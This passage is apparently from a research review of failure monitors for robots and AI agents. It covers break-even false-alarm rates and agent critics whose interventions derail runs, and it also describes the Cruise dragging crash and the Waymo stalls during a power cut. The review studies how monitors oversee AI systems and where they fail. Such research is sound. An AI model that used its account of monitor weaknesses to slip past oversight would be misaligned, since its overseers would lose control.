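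1. A simulated robot arm attempts a task. Every 8 or 10 time steps, the simulator saves a checkpoint, which contains the complete state of the robot, the objects and the policy.
2. The researchers restore a checkpoint and let the policy continue, with small random changes to the arm's movements. They do this four times, and 16 times if the result is close.
3. They restore the same checkpoint again, but first run a fixed recovery manoeuvre. The arm pauses, puts down whatever it may be holding and draws back before the policy resumes.
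4. They repeat this for every checkpoint, which gives an estimated chance of success for each response at each moment.

Every branch has to finish by the original deadline of 220 steps. Let $Q(s_t, a)$ be the chance that response $a$, started from the state $s_t$ at time $t$, completes the task before the deadline, and let $A$ be the set of available responses. The recoverability horizon is

$$H = \max\{t \mid \max_{a \in A} Q(s_t, a) \ge \tau\},$$

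the last checkpoint from which at least one response has a chance of at least $\tau$. The main analysis uses $\tau = 50\%$. The estimates are deliberately cautious, so two successes in four branches count as a chance of only about 35%. In one failed attempt, the horizon was step 48. An alarm at step 60 would have correctly predicted the failure, but too late for either response to be likely to work.

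The table shows how many failed attempts had at least one recoverable checkpoint. The policies are two vision-language-action models. "Altered tasks" are standard tasks with variations, such as noise in the camera images.

| Policy and setting | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
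| OpenVLA-OFT, noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, very noisy movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, allowing either response made 34 of the 66 failures recoverable. The other 32 had no recoverable checkpoint. Continuing can succeed where the original attempt failed because the small random changes sometimes free the robot from whatever it was stuck on. Without those changes, continuing never succeeded in the 61 attempts that the researchers could replay exactly, but the manoeuvre could still recover 31 of them.

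The chance to recover often disappears early. In the 14 attempts that were recoverable by continuing, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. In the attempts that the manoeuvre could save, the median was later, at step 64. With noisy movements, however, the manoeuvre made fewer failures recoverable. One likely reason is that it takes 20 to 30 steps and interrupts attempts that might have corrected themselves.

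These figures depend on what the robot can do as much as on its situation. A better recovery routine could save some of the 32 attempts that are now hopeless, which would make the same alarms more useful.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm can also simply end the attempt. Somebody puts the objects back, and the robot starts again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all losses in resets and assume that the median successful attempt takes time worth 0.1 resets.

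A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time until the deadline. A false alarm causes a reset and a new attempt that nobody needed. The monitor breaks even when its false-alarm rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c_t\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}, \qquad \Delta = 1 + c_t\,(t_{\text{fa}} - \bar{T}_s).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

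- $p$ is the share of attempts that fail.
- $d$ is the share of failures that trigger an alarm.
- $c_t$ is the cost of one time step.
- $T_f$ is the average length of those failed attempts without an alarm, and $t_d$ is the average time of their alarms.
- $t_{\text{fa}}$ is the average time of a false alarm, and $\bar{T}_s$ is how long those successful attempts would have taken on average.
- $\Delta$ is the immediate cost of a false alarm, which is one reset minus the time saved by cutting the attempt short.
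- $C_{\text{never}}$ is the average cost of completing the task, including any retries, without a monitor.

One of the monitors resembles a hand-written progress condition. It raises an alarm when the gripper has not moved by more than 1 cm between checkpoints for too long. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, $p = 0.1372$, $d = 0.879$, $T_f = 220$, $t_d = 133$, $t_{\text{fa}} = 61.9$, $\bar{T}_s = 116$ and $C_{\text{never}} = 0.297$. The median success took 97 steps, so $c_t = 0.1/97 \approx 0.00103$. This gives

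$$\Delta = 1 + 0.00103 \times (61.9 - 116) \approx 0.944$$

and

$$f^* = \frac{0.1372}{0.8628} \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.00103 \times 87}{0.944 + 0.297} \approx 1.0\%.$$

In 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail and 863 succeed. The monitor stops about 121 of the failures and saves 87 steps each time, equivalent to 0.09 resets, for a total saving of about 11 resets. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.24 resets, so about nine false alarms cancel the saving. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. That is about 63 false alarms, which waste the equivalent of 78 resets.

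Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have to limit false alarms to 2.8 to 3.3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5, for its alarms to be worth acting on.

### Comparing monitors with doing nothing

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four families of monitor, including one modelled on SAFE. On the altered tasks, they could not show that acting on any monitor's alarms was better than never intervening. The SAFE-style monitor was good at ranking failures above successes, but its main version had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%, against a target of 5%.

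Standard measures of accuracy and timing would have missed the problem. Across several settings, the monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on those measures, but on the cost measure they never did better than doing nothing in 15 comparisons. The standard measures overlap, so the 75 comparisons are not independent. This discrepancy arises partly because, as in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, the length of an attempt alone perfectly separated failures from successes.

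Responding to alarms with the recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset cut the extra cost of using a monitor by a factor of 3 to 13, more than would be expected from the accuracy scores. However, using a monitor still did not clearly reduce the overall cost. When thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response had a threshold so high that the monitor raised no alarms on new attempts.

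A monitor is more likely to be worth using when failures are common, because the factor $p/(1-p)$ rises with the failure rate $p$. It is 0.16 for a policy that fails in 14% of attempts and 1 for a policy that fails in half of them. The SAFE-style monitor saved money in three of six tests with the noisy policy, and the largest saving came where 34% of attempts failed. A monitor may therefore stop being worth using after the policy improves.

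### What the calculation assumes

Changing the value placed on time did not make the progress monitor worthwhile in the range tested. The monitor produced a net loss at every value from 0.05 to 0.5 resets per successful attempt. At 0.5 resets, the break-even rate rises to about 4%, still well below 7.25%.

The assumption that a failure only wastes time matters much more. All 262 failures in the study were attempts that ran out of time, and the cost model includes no broken objects or injured people. If every uninterrupted failure broke a cup, a loss equal to one reset, and every alarm on a failed attempt came early enough to save the cup, the break-even rate for the progress monitor would rise from 1% to about 11%. Its false alarms would then be worth tolerating. Stopping would be even more valuable for a robot that works near children, because a failure could injure someone.

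The result therefore applies best to a robot that moves blocks around, where a failure is a nuisance and someone has to reset the scene. It provides little evidence about a monitor that checks whether a safety limit is exceeded.

Simulation also limits the results on recoverability, because a real robot cannot return to an exact earlier state and its contact with objects is less predictable. The study covers only one simple recovery manoeuvre and two policies. The break-even formula is easier to apply elsewhere, because its inputs come from ordinary records of a robot's attempts. A company could calculate the break-even rate for its own robots if it can put a price on a reset, an hour of delay and any damage.

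### Corrections that derail language-model agents

Software agents provide a second test, with different trade-offs. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, called the critic, to read an agent's steps and predict whether the agent would fail. The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

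An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that the interventions rescue, and $b$ the share of successful runs that they ruin. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,b,$$

so the critic helps only if

$$p > \frac{b}{r+b}.$$

The researchers tested three agents on questions that require facts from several documents, and on simulated household tasks. The table compares each agent's success rate without the critic to the best rate among its four versions with the critic.

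| Agent's model | Questions, no critic | Questions, with critic | Household, no critic | Household, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic improved none of the agents on the questions, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's performance by about 26 percentage points. It helped slightly on the household tasks, where the agents usually failed and it had few successes to disrupt. Only Qwen-3-8B's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

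They recommend a trial on about 50 tasks before turning on such a critic. In their household trial, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic, and interventions rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. At those rates, interventions raise the success rate only if the agent fails more than $0.56/0.68 \approx 82\%$ of the time. The formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B, but an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose about 29 points. The 56% is a rough estimate, because only about one run in nine succeeded without the critic.

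Almost all the harm on the questions came from interventions at the first two steps. An agent that already had the right answer would abandon it and start an unnecessary search, which often triggered more interventions. Interrupting Qwen-3-8B at random, as often as the critic did, gave a 49% success rate, compared with 51% for the critic in the same test. This suggests that most of the damage came from the interruptions themselves, and that a better critic would not have prevented it. A rule against intervening in the first two steps would help.

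Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would fail, would raise success on the questions by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better answer would have added 7 to 11 points. That takes about twice the computation, requires a reliable way to choose the better answer, and suits only tasks that an agent can do twice without consequences, which excludes booking a ticket because the agent may buy two.

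The interventions in this study were simple, and a specific correction might do less harm than a general warning. But richer feedback did not reliably help. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell to 25% when the agent's own model explained the suspected problem.

Restarting a run can work better than correcting it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that abandons unpromising runs and restarts them. It used 15 to 20% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate would have been too high for the simulated robots. But a software agent can often restart without anyone resetting physical objects, so a false alarm wastes little more than the work done so far.

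### Recoveries on a physical robot

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Siemens, report much better results from a monitor on a real robot that packs reels. One arm picks up a reel and hands it to the other, which places it in a box. The monitor, also called RoboMonitor, uses only the written instruction and the camera images. About five times a second, it estimates the current phase (picking, handing over or placing), the chance that something has failed, and whether the task is complete. A separate program then runs a recovery routine that the engineers prepared in advance.

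| | Reels (physical) | Sorting tools (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures during the trials | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| Recoveries triggered by a false alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |

Ajith and colleagues did not run the same trials without the monitor, so its benefit has to be estimated. If each of the 18 failures happened in a different trial, 22 trials had no failure, and adding the 13 recoveries gives the 35 completed trials. The monitor and its recovery routines would then have raised the completion rate from 55% to 88%.

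Several things helped RoboMonitor. Failures were common (18 in 40 trials). The response to an alarm fixed the current attempt instead of discarding it, and the estimated phase can help the program choose a suitable routine. The researchers also trained the monitor on recordings of the same tasks, in which people had labelled the phases and failures, and they knew which recoveries the robot would need. A new kind of failure might have triggered no alarm, or the wrong routine.

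The absence of false alarms is encouraging but rests on few trials. Even if all 40 physical trials had given the monitor a chance to raise a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7%, by the same calculation as for a monitor with no misses. That rate would probably be acceptable for RoboMonitor, because an unnecessary recovery routine is likely to do less harm than a full reset. The results do not contradict RESCUE, whose figures show that a suitable response can make the same alarms far less harmful.

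### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Exponent, an engineering firm, reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped within two seconds. It then drove forward again, reached 12 km/h and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries.

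The second movement was a fallback meant to reduce danger. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose a response to each collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. This time, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and had the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error caused the software to reject that position.

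A camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person. The car finally stopped when a much simpler check detected that its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. This general check on the wheels caught what the detailed analysis of the collision had missed, but only after the car had dragged her.

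Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software was wrong about whether anyone was. Staying still would have been closer to the kind of fallback that Simplex requires, because it did not depend on the car knowing where the pedestrian was. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

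*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests another remedy: after a crash with a pedestrian, the vehicle should wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. Cruise's filing supports the idea behind this remedy, since Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

### Hundreds of cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but their requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and some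 cars stood still while they waited.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, among just over 800 cars. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Stalled cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

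Such a system can have ten times the capacity it normally needs and still leave more than half of the fleet standing if cars ask for help too often. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, all 70 assistants are on duty, and each request takes one minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, about seven assistants are busy at any time. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can answer only 70 requests a minute, which is enough to keep just 350 cars driving. Another 70 cars are being helped, and about 380 are waiting, for more than five minutes each. The rates in this example are invented.

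Each car's request was reasonable on its own. The mistake was to treat the requests as independent, when a single power cut caused most of them. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fallback also depended on a waiting car doing little harm, which was untrue at a crowded intersection. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some stalled cars blocked others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order.

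According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to an outage, so that cars need not request help at every dark traffic light. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo also says it can add assistants when it expects more requests. Extra assistants help only if the company anticipates the surge or can find them within minutes.

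Human confirmation suits the Cruise crash better than the power cut. Crashes with pedestrians are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, and driving over someone cannot be undone, so it is worth waiting several minutes before moving. During a power cut, within minutes, hundreds of cars may reach traffic lights that are out, so they need a response that most of them can carry out without human help.
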